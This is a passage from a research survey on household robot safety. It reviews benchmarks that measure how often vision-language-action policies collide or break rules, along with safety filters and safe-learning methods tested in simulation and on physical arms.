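|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% |

About four in five of CogACT's and π0's successes in cluttered scenes involved a collision. SpatialVLA succeeded half as often but had almost as many successes without a collision, a similarity that success rates alone don't show.

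The researchers then tested π0 on a physical UR5e arm in 216 scenes with up to 16 unrelated objects. It succeeded in 47% of the scenes, and in 33% it succeeded without a collision. About 30% of its successes involved a collision, a far smaller share than in simulation. The two settings aren't directly comparable, since a sixth of the real scenes had no unrelated objects, the real arm had more room, and the researchers had trained π0 on examples from that arm. Additional training with cluttered scenes raised success to 65% and collision-free success to 48%, but about a quarter of the successes still involved a collision.

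Tests with random clutter can miss rare but dangerous arrangements. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for them. The researchers kept the harmless instruction and added one object that could cause an accident, placing it where the robot usually moves or grasps. If the accident didn't happen, they moved the object about 1 cm toward the gripper's path and tried again, up to ten times. The robot still had a safe way to complete the task.

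With this method, six VLA models behaved unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of runs. OpenVLA had the lowest rate but was also the least capable. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, had a higher success rate in ordinary scenes (97.1%, up from 76.5%) but also behaved unsafely more often in the altered scenes (90.5%, up from 64.9%), probably because a more capable robot more reliably gets to where the hazard is.

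These rates are a worst case because the researchers kept adjusting the scene until something went wrong. Even the initial placements, which they had checked against only one model, led to unsafe behavior in 38.7% to 57.0% of runs.

The team also tested physical Franka arms running π0 and π0.5 in scenes arranged by hand. The arms normally succeeded more than 90% of the time on three simple tasks, such as putting a carrot on a bowl. When the researchers laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the way, the robots grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. Someone could easily leave a knife on top of the vegetables, so a household robot should at least be able to handle that.

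### Learning from collision-free demonstrations

The policies in SafeStage had no special training for its hazards. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when robots learn from safe examples. It has 60 simulated tasks that require movement. The robot must grasp objects in a suitable place, work alongside a person, avoid obstacles on a table, or avoid a hand that is holding something. A third of the tasks use objects, positions or wording that the training examples don't include.

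The researchers used a motion planner to produce 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for the 40 easier tasks, then trained eight VLA models on them. Any safety violation ends a run and counts as a failure, so the success rate includes only runs without violations. Averaged over all 60 tasks, it was 64% for π0.5, the best model, 57% for GR00T N1.6, 15% for π0 and 8% for OpenVLA. π0.5's lowest rate was 35%, for grasping objects in unfamiliar orientations.

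The type of training made a large difference to π0.5:

| Training for the benchmark | Success | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 75.7% |
| Demonstrations without obstacles | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| 50 collision-free demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% |
| 500 collision-free demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% |

The last two rows come from tasks where the robot must avoid an unfamiliar object in someone's hand. The first two may cover a different set of tasks, so the comparison is approximate, but the difference in collisions is large enough to matter. Using ten times as many demonstrations brought only a small further improvement.

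With 500 demonstrations, only about a fifth of π0.5's failures involved a collision. Cui and colleagues found that the trained models often failed harmlessly, by hesitating until time ran out, getting stuck in an awkward pose or picking up the wrong object. The tasks were feasible. In the hand-avoidance tasks, a conventional planner that knew the exact position of everything completed 87% of runs without a collision.

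The improvement was sensitive to how objects were arranged. When the researchers changed the layout of the tabletop tasks, π0.5's success rate fell only slightly, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.3%. The simulated people were also much more predictable than real ones.

### Rules about what happened earlier

A robot that puts salad in a bowl can contaminate it if its gripper touched raw chicken a minute earlier. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) checks for such cases with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Under one rule, a robot that has touched raw food may not grasp ready-to-eat food until it has sanitized its gripper. Under another, a robot that has started putting an object into a cabinet may not let go until the object is fully inside. A program checks 20 such rules every 50 ms.

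The researchers count violations per opportunity, so a robot can't look careful merely because it does little. If one robot picks up 100 glasses and drops 5, and another picks up 10 and drops 2, the second drops fewer glasses but is four times as likely to drop any glass it picks up.

They applied the rules to seven policies, five of them on 50 simulated kitchen tasks and all seven on 40 simpler tabletop tasks. Each policy attempted each of its tasks 50 times. Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of kitchen runs and 3% to 27% of tabletop runs broke at least one rule. Violations were more common on longer kitchen tasks, rising from 12% of runs on the simplest tasks to 60% on the longest.

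Within each policy, failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones. In SafeStage, success and failure were about equally unsafe. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In an ordinary kitchen task, a clumsy robot both fails and bumps into things, whereas SafeStage's tasks offer a direct but unsafe route to success. The one exception in the kitchen was serving food, where successful runs had about 10 violations per 100 opportunities, compared with about 6 across all runs.

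Huang and colleagues conclude that capability and safety are separate, and that the most capable policies are often the least safe on complex tasks. The finding on complex tasks rests on only five policies, and the correlation was not statistically significant. On the tabletop tasks, more capable policies were clearly safer. A comparison of three versions of GR00T N1.5 is better evidence that capability and safety are separate. With different training, success in the kitchen rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations stayed at about 5 per 100 opportunities. The more capable versions held objects more steadily but were worse at getting them fully into containers.

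People remotely operating the same kind of robot in the kitchen broke 0.73% of the rules that applied, compared with 6.6% for the policies. The human recordings included only successful runs, so the comparison somewhat favors people, but the gap suggests that most of the policies' violations are avoidable.

### Recognizing a hazard is different from avoiding it

Other tests only require a model to recognize a hazard in a text, an image or a video. One is Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet and colleagues used to evaluate their machine-written rules. Its successor, ASIMOV-v2, adds video. IS-Bench comes closer to testing action, because the model has to notice household risks and add precautions to a plan. However, the plan consists of named skills, so the test doesn't measure how a robot arm would carry them out.

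*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model could serve as a safety monitor for a household robot. It uses 438 videos of robots about to cause harm, made with a video generator and a physics simulator. Some of the scenarios draw on injury reports from American hospitals. For each video, people marked when the dangerous movement becomes visible, when it can no longer be stopped and when the harm occurs. A warning gets full credit only if it comes after the first of these moments and at least 200 ms before the second.

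It makes sense to test timing, but 200 ms is probably too short, since an arm carrying water or a walking humanoid can need several times as long to stop. Every video also contains a hazard, so a model that always raised the alarm would have a perfect detection rate. A second measure partly corrects for this by counting how many warnings came between the start of the dangerous movement and the harm. Pu and colleagues found that models often overlooked important objects, misjudged when events happened and struggled to work out physical causes. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer ones may do better.

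Cui and colleagues ran a recognition test alongside their movement tests. Two models saw a picture and an instruction, and had to refuse if carrying it out would be unsafe. They refused in 40% and 72% of trials when the request seemed harmless but ignored basic physics, and in only 20% and 36% when the danger depended on subtler features of the scene. The eight models that controlled the arm didn't take this test, so the results don't show whether a model that is good at spotting hazards also moves safely.

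SafeStage's specific warnings told the robot what the hazard was, and safe success still fell, which suggests that identifying a hazard for a robot may not be enough to make it act safely. Huang and colleagues found something similar with a version of GR00T. A short safety prompt reduced its success rate from 43.9% to 26.4%, but the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 69.4%. A long prompt that listed specific precautions reduced success to 6.9% and violations to 65.1%. The absolute figures are uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the same version has 54.7% success and violations in 35.5% of runs, but both prompts clearly reduced success much more than violations.

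Pham and colleagues found a similar gap in navigation between the information agents received and how they acted. They tested whether the scores agents gave to their possible next moves predicted a collision within three steps. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the accuracy of these predictions ranged from 0.30 to 0.67. A simple calculation from the depth cameras achieved 0.76 to 0.83. The cameras had usually captured the obstacle, but the agents' scores didn't reliably reflect it. The agents may have represented the danger somewhere inside their networks, but the researchers didn't examine this.

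A robot can also recognize a hazard and choose the right response but lack the skill to carry it out. To move the bottle off the coffee can, it has to grasp the bottle without tipping it, find a stable place for it and then return to the can. Correctly describing these steps doesn't show that a model can perform them.

### How definitions affect the rates

The share of successes that are unsafe depends heavily on what counts as unsafe and on how researchers set up the scenes.

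| Test | What counts as unsafe | Hazards | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, simulated arm | breaking one condition chosen for the task | built into every task | 65% to 79% |
| Rasouli and colleagues, simulated arm | any contact with an unrelated object | random clutter | 65% to 80% |
| Rasouli and colleagues, real arm | any contact with an unrelated object | up to 16 unrelated objects | about 30% |
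| Pham and colleagues, simulated navigation | any forward step cut short | ordinary routes | 38.5% to 56.8% |

A robot that never moves has a violation rate of zero. GR00T had the lowest rate of final-state violations in SafeStage, 39.3%, but Luo and colleagues suspect this was partly because it rarely got as far as placing the object. The safe success rate avoids this problem because an idle robot scores zero, but so does any robot that fails the task, whether it does no harm or breaks a vase. A buyer would need both the safe success rate and the violation rate.

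Researchers also choose the thresholds by hand. SafeStage could count harmless touches because it registers a contact when the force exceeds 0.1 N, roughly the weight of two sheets of paper, for several frames. SafeManip tolerates forbidden contact for up to one second, so a quick blow that topples a vase might not break its contact rule.

Huang and colleagues checked their choices against a human reviewer. The reviewer examined all 81 violations the program had found in recordings of human-operated robots, along with 19 cases it had labeled safe, and agreed with it every time. Changing six of the seven thresholds made no difference to the results, but doubling the seventh, the contact tolerance, to two seconds reduced agreement from 100% to 75%. The audit is good evidence that the program rarely raises false alarms on such recordings. However, 19 cases labeled safe are too few to estimate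 reliably how many violations the program misses, and the audit didn't include the policies' own runs.

Most of these tests also record only contact, falls or unstable positions and don't model whether anything breaks. OopsieVerse does, using approximate damage formulas. Without such a model, hitting a plastic cup may raise the collision rate as much as hitting a crystal glass, even though the glass is more likely to break.

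## Trials of filters that correct a robot's motions

A safety filter could reduce how often a robot completes its task unsafely, without retraining the policy. In trials, the filter usually has to estimate the positions of obstacles from camera images, which the proofs don't require.

### From a camera image to a corrected motion

AEGIS is Hu and colleagues' filter for VLA models. For example, a robot might be told to put a bowl on top of a cabinet when a milk carton is in the way.

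1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a picture of the scene, and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as "red milk carton".
2. A second model finds that object in the picture and draws a box around it.
3. Depth cameras convert the pixels in the box into points in space. The software removes stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper.
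4. The VLA model proposes a motion, such as moving straight toward the cabinet.
5. If this would bring the two ellipsoids together too fast, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe motion.
6. The arm moves, and the VLA model proposes the next motion.

The correction in step 5 is fast enough, taking about 0.36 ms, or less than 2% of each control cycle. Most of what can go wrong happens in the first three steps.

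### Tests in simulation

To test AEGIS, the researchers created SafeLIBERO by adding everyday obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. The benchmark runs each version 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. The vision-language-action model π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS.

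The robot's success rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because knocking over an obstacle may hide the object the arm is looking for. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The researchers observed that the filter could push the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, where the policy behaved erratically.

The AEGIS paper attributes the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors. Sometimes the software picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or trimmed away part of its shape. AEGIS also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

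VLPSA, from Wilkinson and colleagues, also protects the rest of the arm and any held object, which it encloses in a virtual box. The researchers tested VLPSA and AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, again with 1,600 runs per method. They changed the rules for detecting collisions and successes, so the figures differ from those of Hu and colleagues. They also gave AEGIS the correct name of each obstacle, which removed one source of error.

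| Method | Success | No collision | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

With VLPSA, 8.8% of runs included a collision, about a third of the rate with AEGIS. But the robot completed fewer tasks with VLPSA, and the small difference between their rates of safe success is within the margin of error. Of the successful runs, 63% were unsafe with π0.5 alone, 20% with AEGIS and 6% with VLPSA. A failed attempt usually does a household less harm than a broken object, so VLPSA's results are probably better for a home.

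The results differed widely between types of task. On the longest tasks, safe success was 50.2% with VLPSA and 26.0% with AEGIS. On tasks that varied the goal, it was 53.2% with VLPSA and 76.8% with AEGIS. On tasks that varied the target object, VLPSA reduced success from the unfiltered policy's 49.5% to 39.0%. In some of these failures, π0.5 tried to pick up the wrong object, and the filter prevented it from touching that object.

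The simulator sometimes registers contact between objects that are visibly apart, because it calculates contact from simplified shapes. Wilkinson and colleagues excluded these cases, which made up a larger share of VLPSA's recorded collisions than of the unfiltered policy's. Excluding them could have biased the comparison in VLPSA's favor, but they report that the statistically clear differences remain under the benchmark's original collision criterion.

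A filter must also identify the object the robot is supposed to touch. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) does this using the policy's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image the network relies on. At every step, the filter exempts the object with the most attention and locates all the others again, so it can handle moving obstacles, which the paper added to SafeLIBERO. The approach seems efficient, but if the policy focuses on the wrong object, the filter will exempt that object.

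### The same filters on physical arms

Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a physical Franka arm, in two tasks with two obstacle layouts each. Their video shows the unfiltered policy running into the obstacles and the filtered one going around them, but they did not report success rates or the number of trials.

Wilkinson and colleagues trained π0.5 on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl and ran it on another Franka arm. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras supplied the map of obstacles. The software removed the arm from this map so that the filter wouldn't make the arm try to avoid itself. The policy proposed new motions 10 times per second and the filter ran 150 times per second, so the arm could react to an obstacle between proposals.

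On a cluttered table, the unfiltered arm completed the task but hit several objects, while the filtered arm completed it without a collision. In a longer run, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The arm delivered a banana twice, and the calculated safety margin stayed positive.

These demonstrations show that the sensors and the filter can keep up with a person moving nearby, but they were not a counted series of trials, so the 91.2% collision avoidance rate applies only to the simulator. A mobile household robot would probably have a less complete view than a fixed arm with four such sensors.

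### Two arms that can hit each other

A robot with two arms can also damage itself or the object it is holding. *CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) trained a neural network to estimate this risk from the camera images, the positions of the arms and the next 16 planned actions. The network learned from 200,000 simulated examples and then from 350 runs on the physical robot.

If the estimated risk exceeds 0.85, the robot stops and moves its arms apart until the risk falls to 0.30. Between these values, it multiplies its speed by 1 − risk/0.85, so it moves at 41% of its normal speed when the risk is 0.5. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the robot from rapidly stopping and starting.

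The researchers tested six policies on five tasks with a physical two-armed robot. They ran 30 trials of each combination with CoFreeVLA and 30 without it, for 1,800 trials in total. With CoFreeVLA, the average collision rate fell from 54% to 23%, and the success rate rose from 45% to 61%. Collisions fell for every policy on every task, but the exact figures are uncertain because 14 of the 30 collision rates reported with CoFreeVLA, such as 29% and 31%, can't result from 30 trials.

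For one policy, stopping alone reduced collisions from 62% to 42%, but only 31% of the stopped runs went on to finish the task. Adding the recovery motion reduced collisions to 34%, and 68% of the stopped runs finished. The full system, which also retrains the policy to prefer low-risk plans, reduced collisions to 25%, and 82% of the stopped runs finished.

False alarms remained a problem. The two grippers have to come very close together to remove the cap from a pen. In one trial, the filter classified this as dangerous and interrupted a valid motion, so the task failed.

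CoFreeVLA also generates several plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. Choosing the safest plan may be harder than raising an alarm, according to simulations in Bolla's *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026). The best of Bolla's learned models that were given the proposed action distinguished dangerous cases from safe ones about 86% of the time. But a model given only the situation did just as well, so the score mainly reflected how dangerous the situation was. Given a safe and an unsafe action in the same situation, the models picked the safe one only 55% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

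Bolla's models learned from one policy's data, and few of their training situations offered both safe and unsafe actions, so better data might help. Still, the result is a reason to prefer simple responses. When Bolla replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator, lifting the arm whenever the simulator predicted this would be safer than π0.5's planned motion achieved most of the safety gain, without ranking alternatives.

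### Turning common sense into limits on motion

A collision filter would let a robot carry a cup of water over a laptop. Brunke and colleagues prevent this by adding rules from a language model. Their software first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 images and labels the objects in it. It then asks the language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) about each object in combination with the one the robot is carrying. The answers produce three types of restriction:

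- **Position:** the cup may not be above the laptop. The software extends the laptop's shape upward beyond the robot's reach and treats the whole column as an obstacle.
- **Caution:** near certain objects, the robot must approach the boundary more slowly. In one experiment, the researchers cut the permitted approach rate to a quarter.
- **Rotation:** the gripper should keep the cup upright. This is a penalty for tilting and not a strict limit, because a strict one could leave the robot with no permitted motion.

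The software identifies restrictions much more accurately when it asks a language model about each pair of objects separately than when it asks for the complete list at once. On a test set of more than 50 restrictions, a single request for the list found 78% of the correct ones, and 29% of its answers were correct. Separate questions found 99%, and 60% of the answers were correct. With separate questions, the robot would therefore miss few hazards but obey many unnecessary rules. The researchers adjusted the wording until it did well on their validation data, so the figures may be optimistic for a new home. Newer language models may do better.

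In the physical tests, a person steered a Franka arm by remote control in eight combinations of scene and carried object, with five runs for each. The table shows the share of time the arm broke a restriction in four of these combinations.

| Carried object and scene | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
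| Lit candle, laptop and books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The semantic filter had no violations in its 40 runs. This is good evidence that the arm follows the rules it receives, but the measure counts only violations of those rules, so it would not have counted a hazard that the language model missed.

In a real kitchen, the filter also worked with learned policies in five scenarios, with five trials each. It stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurized spray can on a stove. In all the scenes, only the robot moved objects. If a person slid the laptop across the table, the map would be wrong.

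### Recognizing a spill before it happens

Some harms are hard to describe even by forbidding a column of space. If a robot yanks an open bag of candy upward by its closed end, a spill may become inevitable before any candy is visible. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a filter to detect such situations.

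The filter's world model compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. A classifier learns from labeled images which internal states show a spill. Reachability analysis then finds the states from which a spill is unavoidable, according to the model. Before each action, the filter checks whether the predicted next state is too close to any of these states. If it is, a separate safety policy takes over.

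In a simulated task, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one unsafe run, the filter predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, while the classifier alone detected the failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. An alternative based on the estimated probability of failure was very sensitive to its threshold. Making the threshold stricter reduced toppling only from 28% to 22%, while success fell from 68% to 8%.

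The researchers recorded 1,300 runs of a physical Franka arm handling a bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 runs, picked up the bag safely in 150, and spilled candy in 150. They then tested a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. It spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Three of the four spills with the filter involved a single Skittle, and the fourth involved about a quarter of the bag. The filter did not worsen a better policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

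When the researchers replayed a recorded unsafe motion, the filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colors and on a black tablecloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags were stiffer. The researchers suggest that the world model recognized the M&M's bags as similar but couldn't predict how they would move.

This is a serious limitation for a kitchen full of different containers. The filter can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data must include some accidents. Spilling hot oil 150 times would be far more dangerous than spilling Skittles 150 times. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the reachability calculation can all be wrong.

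Their filter would also need a new reachability calculation for each new restriction. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead trains one filter that accepts restrictions in words. The filters reduced collisions, but the robot still collided in 46% to 72% of runs on two tasks where the filters had to rely on camera images.

### Training safety into the policy or adding it outside

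Researchers disagree about whether to train a robot to be safe, as in SafeVLA and ShieldVLA, or to enforce safety with a separate filter. The main argument for training is that the robot can learn to take a different route from the start, while a filter typically corrects only the next motion. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that training can also cover harms that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

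The case for filters is that nobody can train a robot for every home. A filter such as VLPSA can enforce the same limit in an unfamiliar room, works with different policies and doesn't need recordings of accidents. Learned filters, like the one for spills, don't change the policy either, but they depend on their training data as much as a trained policy does.

The guarantees of geometric filters hold only if perception is accurate. Bolla measured how much perception matters by giving a filter an exact copy of the simulator, so the filter could test actions before the robot carried them out. The share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks. When Bolla added errors to the object positions, with a median of 3.2 mm, the gain shrank by 70% on one set of tasks and 34% on another.

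Rare large errors can matter more than typical ones. A camera-based system with a median error of 0.56 mm lost more of the gain than random errors of about the same median size, probably because one in ten of its errors exceeded 3.4 mm. Bolla counted a run as unsafe if an object that should have stayed put moved by more than 5 mm, so small errors mattered more than they usually would. A filter with wider margins could tolerate such errors, but a crowded shelf may not have room for them.

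Filters can also cause failures by pushing the robot into situations that its policy was not trained on. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) compared two filters on a physical Franka arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. One used a control barrier function, which could push the arm off the path its policy had planned. The other only slowed or stopped the arm along that path. In 30 runs with each filter, the arm completed the task 43% of the time with the first and 80% with the second, compared with 77% without a filter.

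Braking along the path works well when the obstacle is a person who will soon move away. If a vase were in the way, the robot would wait forever. Römer and colleagues designed their method for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work. In their tests, a run counted as unsafe if the robot and the person could have collided given their possible movements, whether or not they did. Every unfiltered run was unsafe by this definition.

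The most direct evidence on the dispute comes from Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They gave a physical Franka arm two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, and always placed an obstacle on the direct path. All policies learned from 200 demonstrations per task, but the type of demonstration differed. The arm took the ordinary path in some, while in others it took curved or sideways paths with no obstacle present, or went around an obstacle in several ways. The filter followed AEGIS's design. The table shows the safe success rate over 20 runs.

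| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary paths, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoiding obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented collisions in all 240 filtered runs in the table, but π0.5 with ordinary training then almost never finished the task. Without the filter, it had completed the sponge task in 30% of runs and the drawer task in 45%, always with a collision. In SafeLIBERO, by contrast, AEGIS raised the success rate, probably because collisions there often ruined the task, whereas here the arm could sometimes hit the obstacle and carry on.

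Better training alone did not prevent all collisions. In the sponge task without the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on obstacle avoidance. Under unfamiliar obstacle conditions, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter, all four rates were 100%.

For collisions with a clearly visible obstacle, these results support combining a filter with varied training. The filter prevents the collision, and the training helps the policy finish the task from wherever the filter has pushed it. The training doesn't necessarily have to include accidents, obstacles or even the same task. When Huang and colleagues combined 100 obstacle-avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task with 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, the rate of safe success on the drawer task rose from 5% to 65%.

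## Trials of robots that learn on real hardware

The filters above correct policies that are already trained. A robot that learns by trial and error on real hardware has a harder problem, because it must act before it knows what its actions do. A robot car, for example, has to take a bend at speed to find out how far it slides, and it can't undo a crash. Vignola and colleagues point out that under such uncertainty every action is partly an experiment, even one expected to be safe. Learning also takes many attempts, and someone usually has to put everything back in place between them.

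### A race car with a cautious policy to fall back on

Wendl and colleagues tested their algorithm, SOOPER, on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The controller set the steering and throttle 60 times per second. There were delays in both the car's response and the motion-capture system that tracked it.

Hitting a tire added the car's kinetic energy to the cost, so a hit at twice the speed counted four times as much. Leaving the arena also added to the cost. The limit applied to the expected total cost of a run, so a light hit didn't necessarily break it.

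The car started with a cautious policy trained in a simulator, which took over whenever a pessimistic forecast of the total cost reached the allowed limit. Between drives, the algorithm trained a bolder policy in a learned model of the car. A run in this model ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the algorithm credits the bolder policy with only a low estimate of the reward the cautious one would earn from there. If that estimate is 4 and a route that keeps clear of the tires would earn 8, the bolder policy does better by learning the route than by triggering a takeover. It also earns a bonus for exploring situations where the model is uncertain.

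The researchers repeated the training five times. The average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and the final policy earned about twice the reward of the cautious one. They got a similar result when the cautious policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving instead of a simulator.

These are average costs, so they don't show how often the car touched a tire. On hardware, the researchers compared SOOPER only with its own starting policy, so the trial doesn't show whether a simpler algorithm would have crashed more. They tested other algorithms in simulation, where only SOOPER stayed within the budget on every task.

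In another of their simulations, the fallback was a hand-written policy that only braked. The robot still kept to its budget but learned more slowly than with a fallback that could already do a version of the task. For a household robot learning to carry a cup, a cautious way of carrying it may therefore be a more useful fallback than an emergency stop.

### Requiring every model to predict safety

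Vignola and colleagues used the same car and a similar task. They first recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy and trained five neural networks to predict the car's behavior. Their algorithm then looked for a policy that kept the total safety penalty within a set limit according to all five networks. The limit was 15, which allowed minor contact with the tires but not a hard collision.

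Suppose the five networks predict costs of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 27 for a new policy. The average is 11, which is below the limit of 15, so a method that relied on the average would try the policy. Vignola and colleagues' method would reject it because one network predicts a cost above the limit.

The algorithm also requires each policy to visit situations where the predictions are uncertain enough for the car to learn something. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the best predicted reward already does this, so the car doesn't explore more than it needs to.

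Over 75 runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget throughout. A version that used the average prediction incurred higher costs during training. The comparison is useful because both versions began with the same data and differed mainly in how they treated disagreement between the networks. But the researchers repeated the experiment only three times, and the published results are again average costs, not numbers of collisions.

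The researchers' safety proof applies to a different kind of model, so it doesn't cover this trial. They describe the neural-network version as a heuristic. All five networks learned from the same recordings, so they could all be wrong about a situation missing from them, such as a wet floor.

The two studies share several authors and the car, so they aren't fully independent. Both used motion capture, which a home robot would lack, to measure where the car was and how fast it was moving when it hit something. Tires are also much harder to damage than most things in a kitchen.

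### Gentle movements learned in a simulator

In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) restricted their robot's actions before it began to learn a task. The robot, a Tiago, has two arms on a wheeled base. Controlling it directly means choosing 17 numbers ten times per second, and a robot that chose them at random would soon hit something.

The robot first practiced in a crude simulator without any task. It earned a reward for finding varied movements that each changed one thing, such as the position of its base or the direction of its camera, and left the rest mostly alone. The researchers subtracted a penalty for unsafe movements:

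penalty = 0.01 · ‖a‖² + 0.1 · ‖a − a_prev‖² + 0.2 · collision + 0.05 · excess force

Here a is the current command and a_prev is the previous one. "Collision" and "excess force" are 1 when they occur and 0 otherwise. The first term discourages large commands and the second discourages sudden changes, so the robot learns to move smoothly.

The result was a set of 1,024 movements, each lasting about five seconds. On the real robot, a new policy learned only which movement to choose. In 50 minutes, it made about 600 choices instead of 30,000.

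The robot learned four tasks: wiping a mark off a whiteboard, wiping one off with an obstacle in the way, pushing trash into a tray, and sweeping trash into a bag held in its other gripper. The researchers compared SLAC with three other methods. SERL learns from scratch and controls the robot directly. RLPD uses data from a simulator and continues learning on the real robot. The third method runs a simulator-trained policy with no practice on the real robot. Every method that learned on the real robot had 50 minutes per task. The table gives successes in ten final trials and then safety violations during real-world learning.

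| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD | Simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteboard | 9, 1 violation | 0, 8 violations | 4, 34 violations | 2 |
| Whiteboard with obstacle | 8, 4 violations | 0, 22 violations | 2, 37 violations | 2 |
| Trash into tray | 9, 0 violations | 0, 6 violations | 3, 26 violations | 4 |
| Trash into bag | 7, 0 violations | 0, 9 violations | 0, 33 violations | 0 |

SLAC's robot had five violations in 200 minutes of learning, or one every 40 minutes, compared with about one every minute and a half with RLPD. Experience in simulation made RLPD's robot more capable than SERL's, but not safer.

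The paper doesn't define a violation precisely. Judging by the penalties, it was probably a collision or excessive force, so five violations could be five light bumps or five hard blows.

Four of SLAC's five violations happened in the task with an obstacle, a trash can. The simulator had contained a whiteboard but no trash can, so the robot could learn to avoid the can only during real practice. The gentle movements probably made collisions less severe, but they couldn't prevent the robot from running into something it had never encountered.

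### Controls that slow the robot near a limit

If engineers know the limits in advance, they can build them into the robot's controls. ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") does this while leaving the robot free to learn within the limits. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the method.

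Each limit is a function k(s) that must not rise above zero. For an arm near a wall, k could be minus the distance to the wall. ATACOM adds a variable μ (mu) for the room that remains, so that

k(s) + μ = 0

The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The robot may move only along this surface, so it has to use up μ as it approaches the wall. The method makes μ harder to change as it gets smaller. In the simplest case, with one limit and an arm whose speed the controller can set directly, this gives

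actual speed = requested speed · α / √(1 + α²), where α = e^(βμ) − 1

The designer chooses β, and a lower value makes the robot slow down farther from the wall. Suppose β is 10 per meter and the policy requests 1 m/s toward the wall. The arm's speed toward the wall is then 0.86 m/s at a distance of 10 cm, 0.10 m/s at 1 cm, and zero at the wall.

The original method also slows the arm when it moves away from the wall. At a distance of 1 cm, the arm would retreat at only 0.10 m/s, so a robot that gets close to a limit tends to stay there and learns slowly. The extension, ATACOM-DC, ignores any limit that the requested movement would take the robot away from, so the arm can retreat at the full 1 m/s. This doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, which already assumes a perfect model of the robot and its limits.

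Magliano and colleagues cite earlier work that used ATACOM to fine-tune an air hockey policy on a real robot. They tested their extension of ATACOM only in simulation, where it sped up learning and sometimes improved final performance. Air hockey suits the method because the edges of the table are known and don't move. In a kitchen, an engineer would need a formula for every object the robot must not hit. A later version can learn the limits from data, but the robot then needs experience of what counts as a violation.

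The method also generally assumes that the robot doesn't reach more limits at once than it has independent ways to move. An arm with seven joints could reach more than seven limits at once in a crowded cupboard.

### Making the mistakes in simulation

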